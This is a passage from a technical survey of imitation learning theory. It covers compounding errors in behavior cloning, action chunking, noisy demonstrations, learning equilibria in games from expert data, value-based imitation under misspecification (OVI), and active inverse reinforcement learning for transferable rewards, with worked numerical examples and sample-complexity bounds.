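where L and M limit how fast the policy and its slope may change. In one version of the problem ε_n is 1/n. Going from 100 steps to 200 then multiplies the number of demonstrations needed for a given small loss by 1.05^100, or about 130. In the 2010 analysis, doubling the horizon could only quadruple the loss.

The bound holds however the learner uses the data, so it applies to behavior cloning, offline reinforcement learning and any IRL method that never interacts with the environment. It holds even if the learner knows the cost function, but not if the learner knows the dynamics, because the learner can then restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

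More complicated policies can also escape. Suppose the drift is multiplied by either 1.1 or −1.1 at every step, and the learner doesn't know the sign. If d is the current drift, a policy that adds −1.1d at odd steps and 1.1d at even steps removes the drift within two steps in both cases, though with −1.1 the drift first grows to 2.2 times its original size. Simchowitz and colleagues describe similar policies that use randomness or abrupt changes.

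These tricks can fail when the system is unstable without the expert's corrections. The loss of any learner without interaction can then be on the order of min{2^H ε_n, 1}, even if its policy is random, abrupt or dependent on the whole past. The theorem requires the number of state variables to grow with the logarithm of H. For H = 20 steps, 30 variables are enough, and the factor 2^H is about a million.

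Simchowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks on the hard stable problem. The longer ordinary cloning trained, the worse it performed when deployed, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random actions beat every learned policy because the system corrected itself. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better than ordinary cloning and improved further when they carried out 4 or 8 planned actions at a time.

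### Planning several actions at once

Robotics engineers already used this last technique, called action chunking. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why it helps in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. While the robot carries out a planned sequence, it doesn't react to its own errors, so it can't amplify them, and if the system is stable on its own, the errors shrink.

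Suppose a learner drives vehicle 2 but believes it is driving vehicle 1. If it corrects the drift at every step, the drift grows by a factor of 2.375 each time. If it instead plans 20 steps at a time, it makes one wrong correction, expects the vehicle to be at rest, and plans to do nothing for the other 19 steps. The drift rises to 2.6 times its original size, then fades to about a quarter of the original before the next plan begins.

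The theorem assumes that the system is stable on its own and that the learned policy would be stable in some imagined system, which need not resemble the real one. If the chunks are longer than a threshold, the learner's deviation from the expert is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, with no dependence on H. The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. Zhang and colleagues don't prove that ordinary training produces such a policy, and they list this as a limitation.

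In tests on a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool, with 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while merely predicting longer sequences had a small, temporary effect. The arm meets the stability condition because its policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them. HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, has no such controller, and chunking failed badly on it.

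### Pushing the expert off course

For unstable systems the demonstrations themselves have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations:

1. Record half of the demonstrations as usual.
2. In the other half, let the expert choose an action, add a small random push before the system carries it out, and record the action that the expert chose.
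3. Train a policy on all of the data by ordinary behavior cloning.

The push gives the vehicle a drift d, and the expert's next action shows how to respond to it. The response is −1.5d in vehicle 1 and 0.875d in vehicle 2, so one noisy demonstration is enough to distinguish them. The noise doesn't have to reach every state, because a learner's errors enter the system through its actions, as the pushes do. The directions in which errors grow fastest are therefore also the ones where the noise produces the most data.

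Training only on noisy demonstrations would leave a permanent error. Where the expert's rule is curved, its responses around the usual path don't determine its response on the path, so the learner's squared error can stay on the order of σ⁴, where σ is the noise level. The clean demonstrations remove this error.

If the expert keeps the system stable and the dynamics and both policies are smooth, the learner's squared deviation from the expert, summed over the episode, is at most on the order of H/σ² times its squared action error on the mixed data. The factor H replaces the earlier 2^H. The noise level σ can stay fixed at a value that depends on how smooth the system is, and more noise is better up to that value.

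On HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, a single round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger and DART, which repeatedly adjusts the noise to the learner's errors. On the humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than the single round. Recording the noisy action instead of the expert's intended one ruined the policy.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require adaptive queries in this setting. That claim is about how the error grows with the horizon. They leave open how much repeated interaction could still add, and they don't compare the effort needed to collect the two kinds of data. They note that random pushes may be undesirable for robots that do delicate work. A person may also find it hard to work while a machine disturbs every movement. The paper's smoothness assumption also excludes experts who switch abruptly between actions.

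### A room that the experts avoid

Games pose a different difficulty, which appears even with two actions. Robots A and B play for ten steps, and whatever A earns, B loses. At the first step, B chooses one of two rooms for the rest of the episode. In the neutral room, neither robot scores. In the other room, A presses one of two buttons at each step, earning 0.5 for the correct button and losing 1 for the wrong one.

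Expert A knows the right button, so B would lose 4.5 by going to that room. Expert B always picks the neutral room. The two experts are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Every demonstration therefore shows only the neutral room, so a clone of A has to guess which button to press in the other room. If it guesses evenly, it loses 0.25 per step, and an opponent who enters the room wins 2.25. No way of guessing does better against both possible arrangements of the buttons. More demonstrations don't help, and neither does knowing how the players move between rooms.

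A robot acting alone could ignore the second room, because its own copied actions would never lead there, but in a game an opponent can steer it into that room. Researchers therefore replace suboptimality with the Nash gap, which is A's expected total when the best possible A plays the learned B, minus A's expected total when the learned A plays the best possible B. The gap is zero only at an equilibrium, and in the example it is 2.25.

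### Measuring what the demonstrations miss

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, gave the first bounds on how much expert data is needed to learn an equilibrium. They measure how well the demonstrations cover the states an opponent could lead the learner to. They consider matches in which one player follows the expert and the other plays a best response to some policy. For each state and step, they divide the probability of reaching the state in such a match by its probability in the demonstrations. The measure is the largest of these ratios.

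The result depends on which best responses the measure includes. The narrow measure includes only best responses to the experts, while the wide one, C_max, includes best responses to any policy. In the button game, the narrow measure is 1 because no best response to expert A enters the second room. C_max is infinite because a best response to a bad guesser does enter that room, and the demonstrations never include it. If one recorded episode in 100 included the room, C_max would be 100.

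The first paper proved that offline learning can fail when the narrow measure is infinite, even with known dynamics. It also predicted that the coverage of a cloned policy would approach the narrow measure as data accumulate, so a finite narrow measure would be enough for offline learning. The button game shows that the coverage need not approach the narrow measure, because the clone of A never learns anything about the second room. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, October 2025) settled the question using a three-state game with the same structure. If C_max is infinite, every offline learner has an expected Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60 in some game whose narrow measure is finite.

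When C_max is finite, an offline learner needs on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations for a Nash gap of ε. In the hard game, the players in the avoided room play a coin-guessing game with slightly uneven stakes, so the expert has to randomize. Telling apart two versions of the game whose values differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations of that room, and only about one in C_max demonstrations reaches it. With C_max = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants.

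Behavior cloning needs at most on the order of H⁴SA·C_max²/ε² demonstrations, where A is now the number of actions available to the player with more of them. Freihaut and colleagues call behavior cloning rate-optimal on this basis, which is true of the dependence on ε. The upper bound is still larger than the lower bound by a factor of H⁴SA·C_max, so another offline method could need far less data.

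### Asking the expert where an opponent would go

In the button game, a learner can send B into the second room and ask expert A for a label there. If the right button is the same at every step, that one label is enough to identify it. The difficulty is finding such rooms in a larger game. BLADES, an algorithm from 2024, already queried the expert, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of states and it had no bound on the number of labels.

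Freihaut and colleagues proposed two methods with polynomial bounds. MAIL-BRO assumes an oracle that returns a best response to any policy. In each round it plays the learner's current policy against that response, asks the expert what to do in a state reached during play, and shifts the policy toward the answer. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ labels. MURMAIL replaces the oracle with an opponent that it trains, whose reward is the squared distance between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities. It estimates this distance by asking the expert twice in the same state, because the probability that the two answers agree is the sum of the expert's squared action probabilities. The opponent thus learns to lead the learner to the states where the learner imitates the expert worst. Training a new opponent in each round takes many labels, which brings the total to the order of 1/ε⁸, so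 halving the target ε multiplies the number of labels by 256.

The October paper's algorithm, MAIL-WARM, explores once, before it trains any policy. It adapts reward-free exploration, on which AceIRL also relies:

1. Let expert B play against a practice version of A. For each state and step, train the practice player to reach that state at that step, and keep all the policies it tries on the way.
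2. Run N more episodes in which A follows a randomly chosen policy from this collection, and record expert B's actions.
3. Clone B from these records.
4. Swap the roles and do the same for A.

After the first stage, no opponent can reach a state more than 2SAH times as often as the recorded episodes do, except for states that are almost impossible to reach. The algorithm in effect replaces C_max with 2SAH, which is 120 for the button game, with its three states, two actions and ten steps. Cloning ordinary demonstrations has the better bound whenever C_max is well below 2SAH.

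| Method | Expert data for a Nash gap of ε, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | H⁴SA·C_max²/ε² demonstrations |
| Any offline learner, lower bound | C_max/ε² demonstrations |
| MURMAIL | H¹²S⁴A⁵/ε⁸ labels |
| MAIL-WARM | H⁷S³A³/ε² labels |
| Any interactive learner, lower bound | 1/ε² labels |

The interactive lower bound comes from the coin game alone, so MAIL-WARM has the best possible dependence on ε, but its other factors are large. The count in the table covers only the N recorded episodes. The expert also has to play throughout the first stage, which takes on the order of H⁸S⁴A²/ε labels under the paper's settings. This first-stage count is the larger of the two unless ε is below about A/(SH).

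Freihaut and colleagues tested the methods on a three-by-three grid where two players race to a goal in the top right corner. The players can't share a square, which gives 72 states. The first to arrive gets 1 and the other gets −1. Behavior cloning remained exploitable no matter how much data it received. Its Nash gap was smaller when the demonstrations came from a mixture of several equilibria, which covers more of the grid, but more data still didn't shrink the gap. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both improved with more labels, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer. In the earlier paper's experiments, cloning could need less data than MURMAIL when the demonstrations covered the relevant states.

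A designer would need to know C_max to choose between the two approaches. Freihaut and colleagues could calculate it for their three-state game but report that it is hard to compute even on a small grid.

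## 2026: Learners that cannot represent the expert's policy

With continuous actions, a learner can come close to the expert's policy without matching it, but some learners can't come close. A small language model may lack the capacity to reproduce a larger one, and a robot may have different sensors and joints from the person it imitates. The learner's policy class then doesn't contain the expert's policy. This is called misspecification, and it violates the realizability assumption behind the 2024 guarantee for behavior cloning. In July 2026, Viano and colleagues showed that such a learner can still get as much reward as the expert if it can represent the value of each action and can ask the expert questions.

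### What a small learner pays

Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the effect of misspecification with an approximation factor. If the best policy in the class has an error of 0.1% and the factor is 10, the learner may have an error of about 1%, however much data it has. They prove that this factor grows with the horizon when the learner minimizes the logarithmic loss.

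A small example shows why. Suppose a learner has two candidate policies for a drive of 100 steps:

- Policy A copies the expert exactly, except on the one day in 100 when it snows. On that day it gives the expert's action a probability of only 0.01 at every step.
- Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.99 at every step, whatever the weather.

The average log loss per drive is 4.6 for A and 1.0 for B, so training picks B. But B departs from the expert on 63% of days, compared with about 1% for A. Training also picks B for a 10-step drive, where B departs from the expert on 10% of days, so the choice gets worse as the drive gets longer.

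Rohatgi and Block show that a more robust version of next-token prediction reduces the factor to order H, up to logarithms, and that no objective of this type can do better than order H. A learner with unlimited computing time could achieve a constant factor.

Misspecification also hurts interactive methods. More labels don't reduce the term μHε_N in the 2011 bound for DAgger, because ε_N is the error rate of the best policy in the class. Suppose a road has two equally good lanes and a ditch, and driving into the ditch reduces the reward by 2. The expert chooses a lane at each step using a rule that depends on every pixel of the camera image. A learner too small to compute this rule disagrees with the expert about half the time. With μ = 2 and H = 100 steps, the bound allows a loss of 2 × 100 × 0.5 = 100, which is the whole reward, although a learner that avoids the ditch loses nothing.

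Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study IRL methods that search only near the expert's states, as the methods with expert resets do. They prove that these methods avoid compounding errors, even when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, under a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Roughly, for any reward, the policy class must contain a policy that comes close to the best possible improvement on the current one. The learner interacts with the environment, so the expert doesn't have to label more states.

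### Letting the expert act for one step

An earlier result on a different problem already suggested what labels can add. In *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that sees the observations resulting from an expert's actions, but not the actions themselves. Their algorithm, FAIL, trains one policy per step, like forward training. At each step, it looks for a policy whose next observations have the same distribution as the expert's. An adversary measures the mismatch by picking, from a class of test functions, the one that shows the largest difference.

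The tests must include the expert's value function, because it shows whether a difference affects the reward, but this alone does not give a guarantee over the whole episode. Suppose the expert enters room X at step 2 and the learner enters room Y, which is equally good. A test based on value gives the same result for both rooms, so the learner detects no mismatch. But the rooms have different exits, and another test may distinguish them at step 3. Even the expert's own action would fail that test from room Y, and the learner may pick a worse action to reduce the mismatch. To prevent this, the tests for step 2 must detect every difference that matters to the tests for step 3.

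Sun and colleagues also study an interactive version that removes this condition. If the expert can act for one step from room Y, the learner can compare its own next observation with the expert's from the same starting point. The expert's action then passes every test, so the tests only need to include the value function. The policy class still has to contain the expert's policy.

### Knowing what an action is worth

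Viano and colleagues drop the condition on the policy class as well. By the performance difference lemma, a learner loses nothing by choosing a different action from the expert's if both actions have the same Q-value. They assume only that a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions contains the expert's Q-function. Unlike in AggreVaTe, the learner observes only the expert's actions, not rewards or values.

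They give an example with a simple value function and a complex policy, similar to the road with two lanes and a ditch. The learner sees an image of n black or white pixels, and the expert chooses the left or right lane by a rule that depends on the whole image. The expert isn't optimal, because at the second step it takes an action worth 0.5 when one worth 1 is available. The expert's Q-values at the first step are 0.5 for either lane and 0 for the ditch, for every image and every rule.

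A policy class that contains every possible rule has at least 2^(2ⁿ − n − 1) members. The logarithm of this number, which appears in the bound for behavior cloning, is about 700 for n = 10 pixels and 727,000 for n = 20. One class of value functions with two adjustable numbers covers every rule. At most 90,000 functions are needed to approximate this class to within 0.01, and the logarithm of 90,000 is 11.4.

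This separation concerns what a learner must represent, not how hard the task is. Every lane rule earns the same reward, so a cloned policy that followed the wrong rule would lose no reward. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that even always choosing the same action is optimal here. If the reward depended on the lane, the value function would have to encode the complicated rule too.

When the expert is optimal, a designer can turn any policy class that contains the expert's policy into a value class of at most the same size. Each policy becomes a function that gives the maximum value to the actions the policy sometimes takes and zero to all others. These functions may not equal the true Q-function, but they are sufficient for the method below. The construction fails for a suboptimal expert who randomizes. Suppose one button is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and the expert presses the first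 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The constructed function rates both buttons equally, so a learner that follows it presses each half the time and earns 0.4 less per step than the expert.

### OVI, one step at a time

The algorithm, OVI ("on-policy value-based imitation learning"), also follows the order of the episode. For each step h:

1. Run the finished policies for steps 1 to h − 1 in many episodes, and ask the expert for one label in each state reached at step h.
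2. Start with a policy that chooses among all actions at random.
3. Find the function in 𝒬 under which the expert's labelled actions are worth the most compared with the current policy's actions.
4. Multiply the probability of each action a in state x by e^(ηQ(x, a)), where Q is the function just found and η is a small step size. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for K rounds. The policy for step h is the average of the K policies.

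In the road example, the first policy drives into the ditch a third of the time. Its actions are worth 0.33 on average, and the expert's are worth 0.5. The updates move probability from the ditch to the lanes until the two averages are almost equal. Even then, the learner may choose each lane half the time, whatever the image shows, and so disagree with the expert on half of the images.

The guarantee follows from the same argument as for adversarial imitation, except that the candidates in step 3 include the true Q-function instead of the true reward. Step 4 uses no-regret updates, so the average difference between expert and learner over K rounds shrinks like 1/√K. As in forward training, learning one time step at a time keeps the state distribution fixed during these rounds.

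### The price in labels

With probability 1 − δ, OVI reaches suboptimality ε after a number of labels on the order of

H⁵R⁴ · log A · log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and R is the largest total reward of an episode. The size of the policy class doesn't appear. Each label needs its own episode, so the number of environment steps is larger by a factor of up to H.

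The factor 1/ε⁴ comes from using the same labels in all K rounds. The policy in each round depends on the labels, so the guarantee must cover every policy that the updates could produce. Such a policy can combine up to K functions from 𝒬, which multiplies the logarithm of the class size by about K, and K is itself on the order of H²R² log A/ε². If 𝒬 is convex, the average of several of its functions also belongs to it, so a single function describes each policy. The bound then improves to the order of

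H³R² · log(𝒩/δ)/ε²,

where 𝒩 is the number of functions needed to approximate the class at any one step. The two-number class on the road is convex. For its two steps, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives on the order of 10,000 labels for images of any size, ignoring constants. The corresponding guarantee for behavior cloning takes about 7,000 demonstrations with 10 pixels and 7.3 million with 20.

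The dependence on the horizon is much worse than for behavior cloning. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the general bound grows like H⁹, so doubling the episode length multiplies it by 512. Viano and colleagues don't know whether value-based methods need such a strong dependence. A variant, OVI+, draws fresh unlabelled states in every round and needs only H³R² log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε² labels for any class, but the number of practice episodes still grows like 1/ε⁴. Another variant reduces both counts to 1/ε², but it must check value functions one by one, which is impractical for neural networks.

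The theorem also requires 𝒬 to contain the expert's value function exactly. A network too small to represent the expert's policy may also be too small to represent its value function, and Viano and colleagues leave that case open.

### A junction and two levers

Offline learners can't match this result. Suppose a robot comes to a junction where one turning leads to the exit and the other to a room with two levers. Pulling the wrong lever has cost 1, and pulling the correct one has cost 0. The expert always goes straight to the exit, but would pull the correct lever if it ever entered the room. Both turnings therefore have the same value under the expert's policy, and a class of two value functions, one for each lever that could be correct, is enough to include the expert's value function.

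Now suppose there are 1,000 such rare junctions, and the turning that leads to the lever room varies from one to the next. At a junction missing from the demonstrations, an offline learner enters the lever room half the time and then pulls the wrong lever half the time, for an average loss of 0.25. Viano and colleagues prove that with X such junctions, every offline learner needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations in some version of the environment. For X = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, their constants give a lower bound of 3,125 demonstrations. An interactive learner needs only one label in a lever room, because the right lever is the same in every room.

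The bound covers every offline algorithm, but not a learner that knows the dynamics. Such a learner could avoid the lever rooms because the expert never enters them. The bound also doesn't rule out behavior cloning, which needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations here because the logarithm of the number of possible expert policies grows with X.

A stronger negative result applies to offline methods that compute their policy from value functions, for example by giving higher-valued actions a higher probability. Such a policy must give actions of equal value the same probability. Even with a single junction and unlimited demonstrations, it enters the lever room half the time and loses at least 0.25 for one of the two possible levers. The result covers SPOIL, an offline method from 2025, and IQ-Learn, a popular practical method. It does not cover behavior cloning, which copies the expert's turn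 after one demonstration. In 500 simulated runs, SPOIL's loss stayed constant as data accumulated, while OVI's fell to zero.

SPOIL's guarantee requires a stronger assumption, that 𝒬 contains the value function of every policy the algorithm might produce. Viano and colleagues prove that 𝒬 need only contain the expert's value function if the expert is optimal and the demonstrations cover the states the learner may reach. They don't consider this condition easy to meet in practice.

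Knowing the reward is not enough even for an interactive learner. Suppose one turning at each junction leads to a room worth 1 and the other to a room worth 0. The learner knows what every room is worth but not which turning leads to which room. To find out, it has to visit the junction and either ask the expert or try a turning. With X rare junctions, it needs on the order of X/ε episodes, and at least 12,500 when X = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. The limit also applies to OVI, because with 1,000 junctions its value class would need a function for each of the 2^1,000 arrangements of the turnings. The result relies on unknown dynamics and more than one step. For one-step tasks, Joshi and co-workers showed in 2026 that a class containing the true reward is enough, even without interaction.

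In the table, "enough" means that for multi-step tasks, some method needs an amount of expert data that grows only with the logarithm of the class size and polynomially with H and 1/ε.

| The learner's class contains | Offline learner | Interactive learner |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's policy | Enough (behavior cloning) | Enough (DAgger) |
| The expert's value function | Not enough | Enough (OVI), with an extra factor of log A |
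| The reward function | Not enough | Not enough |

### Shrinking the learner's network

Viano and colleagues tested these ideas on four standard control tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners had two layers of 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 or 2 units. Behavior cloning and SPOIL received 10 demonstrations, while DAgger and OVI had the expert label 10 of the learner's own episodes. In both cases, the researchers kept only steps sampled at regular intervals, and they averaged the results over 50 random seeds.

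With 64 units, behavior cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks, but their scores dropped as the network shrank. OVI scored best overall and still did well with only 2 units per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI, especially on the cart and the two-link arm. The two value-based methods clearly beat behavior cloning and DAgger on the cart and the arm, while the two interactive methods did best on the pendulum and the spacecraft.

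Unlike the OVI in the theorem, the version in these experiments trains a single policy for all steps, approximates the updates with neural networks, and mixes states from the expert's episodes with the learner's own. The mixing improved its performance, and Viano and colleagues prove that it lets a variant of OVI succeed under either OVI's assumption or SPOIL's. They tuned all methods with equal-sized networks and kept those settings for the smaller networks. Width is only a proxy for what a network can represent, so the experiments don't show directly that the small networks could represent the value function but not the policy.

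In another test, on an environment with many junctions, OVI's loss fell much faster than DAgger's. DAgger's episodes became more like the expert's as it collected labels, but OVI's stayed just as far from the expert's. OVI is therefore a poor choice if the learner must also reproduce how the expert behaves.

Viano and colleagues also apply OVI to chain-of-thought learning, in which a language model learns to write out its reasoning before the final answer. Each token is an action, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct. The method of Joshi and co-workers treats the whole response as one action, so it must search for the best of about 10^470 possible responses when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the response is 100 tokens long. OVI instead chooses one token at a time, which takes exponentially less computation. But the learner must represent the expert's value function after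 every token, much like a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, and the expert must label the learner's own partial responses. Viano and colleagues ran no experiments with language models, and they leave open whether the reduction in computation holds in practice.

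## 2024–2026: Choosing demonstrations that identify a transferable reward

An interactive learner such as OVI can match the expert's return without learning the expert's reward, but a robot that will work in other environments needs that reward. To recover it from few demonstrations, the learner can choose the state where a demonstration starts or the environment in which the expert gives it. Most rules for these choices had no guarantees. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proved bounds for one rule of each kind.

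### Which state to start from

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) assumes, like the 2009 entropy rule, that the learner knows the dynamics and the expert's reliability η and has a prior over rewards. In each round, the learner picks a start state and receives either a label for that state or a demonstration that begins there.

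If the learner only needs a policy that performs well, rather than the reward itself, the entropy rule can pick the wrong state. Suppose η = 2 and a robot has to pull one of two levers in each of two rooms. In room 1, the left lever is better by either 0.2 or 1.1, with equal probability, so the expert pulls it 60% or 90% of the time, and the entropy is 1 bit. In room 2, the levers are equally good with probability 82%, and each is better by 1 with probability 9%, so the entropy is 0.86 bits. The entropy rule picks room 1, even though the left lever is better there in both cases. Bajgar and colleagues give a similar example in which the expert's two possible probabilities are 99.97% and 99.9994%. The 2009 version of the rule would put both probabilities in the same interval unless it used thousands of intervals, but the objection holds when the differences in reward are smaller.

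In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed that the learner ask about the state with the highest value at risk, meaning the state from which its policy could lose the most, measured by a high quantile of the loss. Suppose a robot pulls a lever in room 1 and then one in room 2. The levers pay 2 and −2 in room 1, and 10 and −10 in room 2, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Half of the episodes start in each room, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot can lose 22 starting from room 1 and 20 starting from room 2, so it asks about room 1. If the expert is reliable, the answer lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while an answer in room 2 would have lowered it to 1. The loss from room 1 is misleading because most of it comes from the choice in room 2. A full demonstration starting in room 1 would show both choices, so this objection applies only to single labels.

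A third rule, from 2023, starts demonstrations where the expert's actions look most random. In a jail cell that no action leads out of, every action is equally good, so the expert acts at random. The learner therefore keeps requesting demonstrations from the cell and learns nothing.

### Asking about the apprentice's mistakes

Bajgar and colleagues propose a rule called PAC-EIG, after "probably approximately correct" and "expected information gain". Each round has three steps:

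1. Under the posterior, find the action most likely to be optimal in each state. These actions form the apprentice policy.
2. Compare the apprentice's action with every alternative in the same state. It can be at least as good, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much. The posterior gives each outcome a probability.
3. For each start state, calculate how much information about these outcomes the expert's answer would provide on average, and ask where this number is largest.

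The threshold is ε(1 − γ) because per-step losses below it sum to less than ε over a discounted episode. The expected information is zero in the jail cell and in the room with the known best lever. If two levers are equally likely to be better by 1 and η = 2, the expert pulls the better one 88% of the time, so one label provides 0.47 bits.

The guarantee concerns the posterior probability that the apprentice policy loses more than ε. As long as this probability exceeds δ for every policy, some state has an apprentice action that is seriously wrong with probability at least δ/S. The same action is optimal with probability at least 1/A. The expert behaves differently in these two cases, so a label there must provide a minimum amount of information. The prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, and dividing it by this minimum bounds the expected number of labels by

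4 log 3 · A³(A − 1)⁴S² / [δ(1 − e^(−η(1−γ)ε))²].

The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and δ of at most 1/2. Its probabilities are only as reliable as the learner's prior.

The bound is very loose. It is about 7 billion labels for the keypad grid with nine squares, five actions, η = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. With 90,000 labels, a learner could instead ask about each square 10,000 times and copy the most frequent answer. By a standard concentration inequality, this policy loses less than ε with 95% probability. The theorem therefore shows that the rule eventually reaches its target, but not that choosing the questions saves labels. Bajgar and colleagues call it the first such guarantee for an expert who makes mistakes, but Melo and Lopes bounded the number of labels for an unreliable expert in 2013, though under stricter conditions on the candidate policies.

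The experiments give more evidence about the savings. On a small grid with a jail cell, the 2023 rule always chose the jail cell, while PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 random instances. On a 10-by-10 grid with two possible start states, a version that weights each state by how often the apprentice visits it reached zero loss within 50 labels. The unweighted version, which the theorems cover, did about as well as the value-at-risk rule, so the weighting seems to account for the advantage. On an 8-by-8 grid where episodes could start anywhere, the value-at-risk rule roughly matched the new rules.

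A variant, Reward-EIG, picks the start state that reveals the most about the reward itself. But some information about the reward is missing from every demonstration in an environment, wherever the demonstration starts.

### What one environment cannot show

Work on reward transfer usually assumes an entropy-regularized expert, who maximizes the total reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus at each step is the entropy of the expert's action probabilities divided by η. As in the 2009 model, the expert takes each action with probability proportional to e^(ηQ(s, a)), but Q now accounts for the expert's later randomness. Each reward has exactly one optimal policy, so a reward of zero everywhere, which would explain any expert who maximizes reward alone, explains only an expert who chooses actions uniformly at random.

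Every reward that explains such a policy π has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + (1/η) log π(a | s),

where V can be any function of the state. This resembles the 2021 formula for the feasible reward set, with one difference. There the penalties for avoided actions were free, but here the expert's action probabilities determine them. Only V remains free, and changing V is potential shaping. On the keypad grid with five actions, the reward consists of 45 numbers, and unlimited demonstrations still leave nine degrees of freedom.

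A second environment with the same reward has different transition probabilities and its own V, and the reward has to satisfy the formula in both environments. If the environments differ in the right way, this determines the reward up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect behavior. Earlier work expressed this as a rank condition. Each environment has a matrix that converts a change in V into a change in the reward, and the two matrices side by side must have rank 2S − 1, which is 17 on the keypad grid.

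### When two environments are different enough

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the condition can be useless to a learner that sees only demonstrations.

In their example, a robot moves between two rooms by pressing one of two buttons, and the expert earns a reward of 1 for every step in the right-hand room. In the first environment, both buttons lead to the left-hand room with probability 0.75, so the expert presses them at random and its choices reveal nothing about the reward. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that when the robot is in the left-hand room, button 1 is slightly more likely to keep it there. Any such difference satisfies the rank condition.

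Suppose the exception has probability 0.26, with η = 1 and γ = 0.9. The expert presses button 1 in the left-hand room 49.8% of the time. An expert with the opposite preference would press it 50.2% of the time, and telling the two apart with 95% confidence takes about 130,000 observations of this choice. If the exception has probability 0.75, the frequencies are 36% and 65%, and about 30 observations are enough. A learner that infers the opposite reward may do badly in other environments. In a third environment, where button 1 moves the agent out of the right-hand room and button 2 keeps it there, this learner leaves 64% of the time, while the expert leaves 34% of the time.

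Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank condition with an angle. The undetectable reward changes in each environment form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. Two such subspaces always share one direction, the constant, and the second principal angle θ₂ measures how far apart they are otherwise. Suppose each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward. Then a policy trained on this reward loses at most

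ε̂ / [C sin²(θ₂/2)]

in any environment with the same states and actions, where C doesn't depend on the angle. Each environment confines the reward to a strip around the truth, and two strips that cross at a small angle have a long overlap. At 10 degrees the bound is 66 times as large as at 90 degrees.

Reaching ε̂ takes on the order of 1/ε̂² demonstrations in each environment. The constant 1/C can be very large because one of its factors grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). It exceeds 10¹⁷ with five actions, γ = 0.9, η = 1 and rewards of at most 1. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability. It identifies what makes a pair of environments useful, but does not give a practical number of demonstrations.

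Experiments on a windy grid agree with the theorem. Two experts faced wind from different directions. Stronger wind made the angle larger, and the recovered reward then transferred better to new wind conditions. A reward from a single expert also transfers approximately if the new environment is close enough to the old one.

### Choosing the next environment

In 2024, Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis proposed environment design, an active method in which the learner asks for a demonstration in the environment where its current reward estimate is likely to do worst. In their experiments, this gave more transferable rewards than using random environments, but they proved no bound. In November 2026, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues published *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a method with a guarantee for a learner that chooses from a fixed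 list of environments.

They assume an entropy-regularized expert whose η the learner knows, and add an error term for experts who deviate from this model. The reward must be linear, θ · φ(s, a), with known features φ and unknown weights θ of bounded size. The learner also needs access to the dynamics because it must compute the best policy in each environment for any weights it considers.

The method measures how informative an environment is by the curvature of its value function V_P(θ), the highest possible total of reward and entropy bonus in environment P under reward weights θ. The slope of V_P with respect to θ is the average feature total that the expert collects, so the curvature measures how much the expert's behavior changes when the weights change. Demonstrations can't reveal a change in the weights that doesn't affect behavior.

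Suppose a robot chooses once between a door to room A and a door to room B. If the rooms are worth the same and η = 1, the expert takes each door half the time, and the curvature with respect to the difference in reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If A is worth 5 more, the expert takes that door 99.3% of the time, and the curvature is 0.007. Neither case gives any information about a room C.

The algorithm has a warm-up phase and an active phase:

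1. During the warm-up, ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn.
2. Estimate θ by finding the weights under which the expert's recorded episodes fall least short of the best possible total, summed over all rounds.
3. Add up the curvature from all rounds so far. For each environment, compare its own curvature with this sum and find the direction in which the ratio is largest. This ratio is the environment's information gain.
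4. Ask for demonstrations in the environment with the largest gain, and return to step 2.

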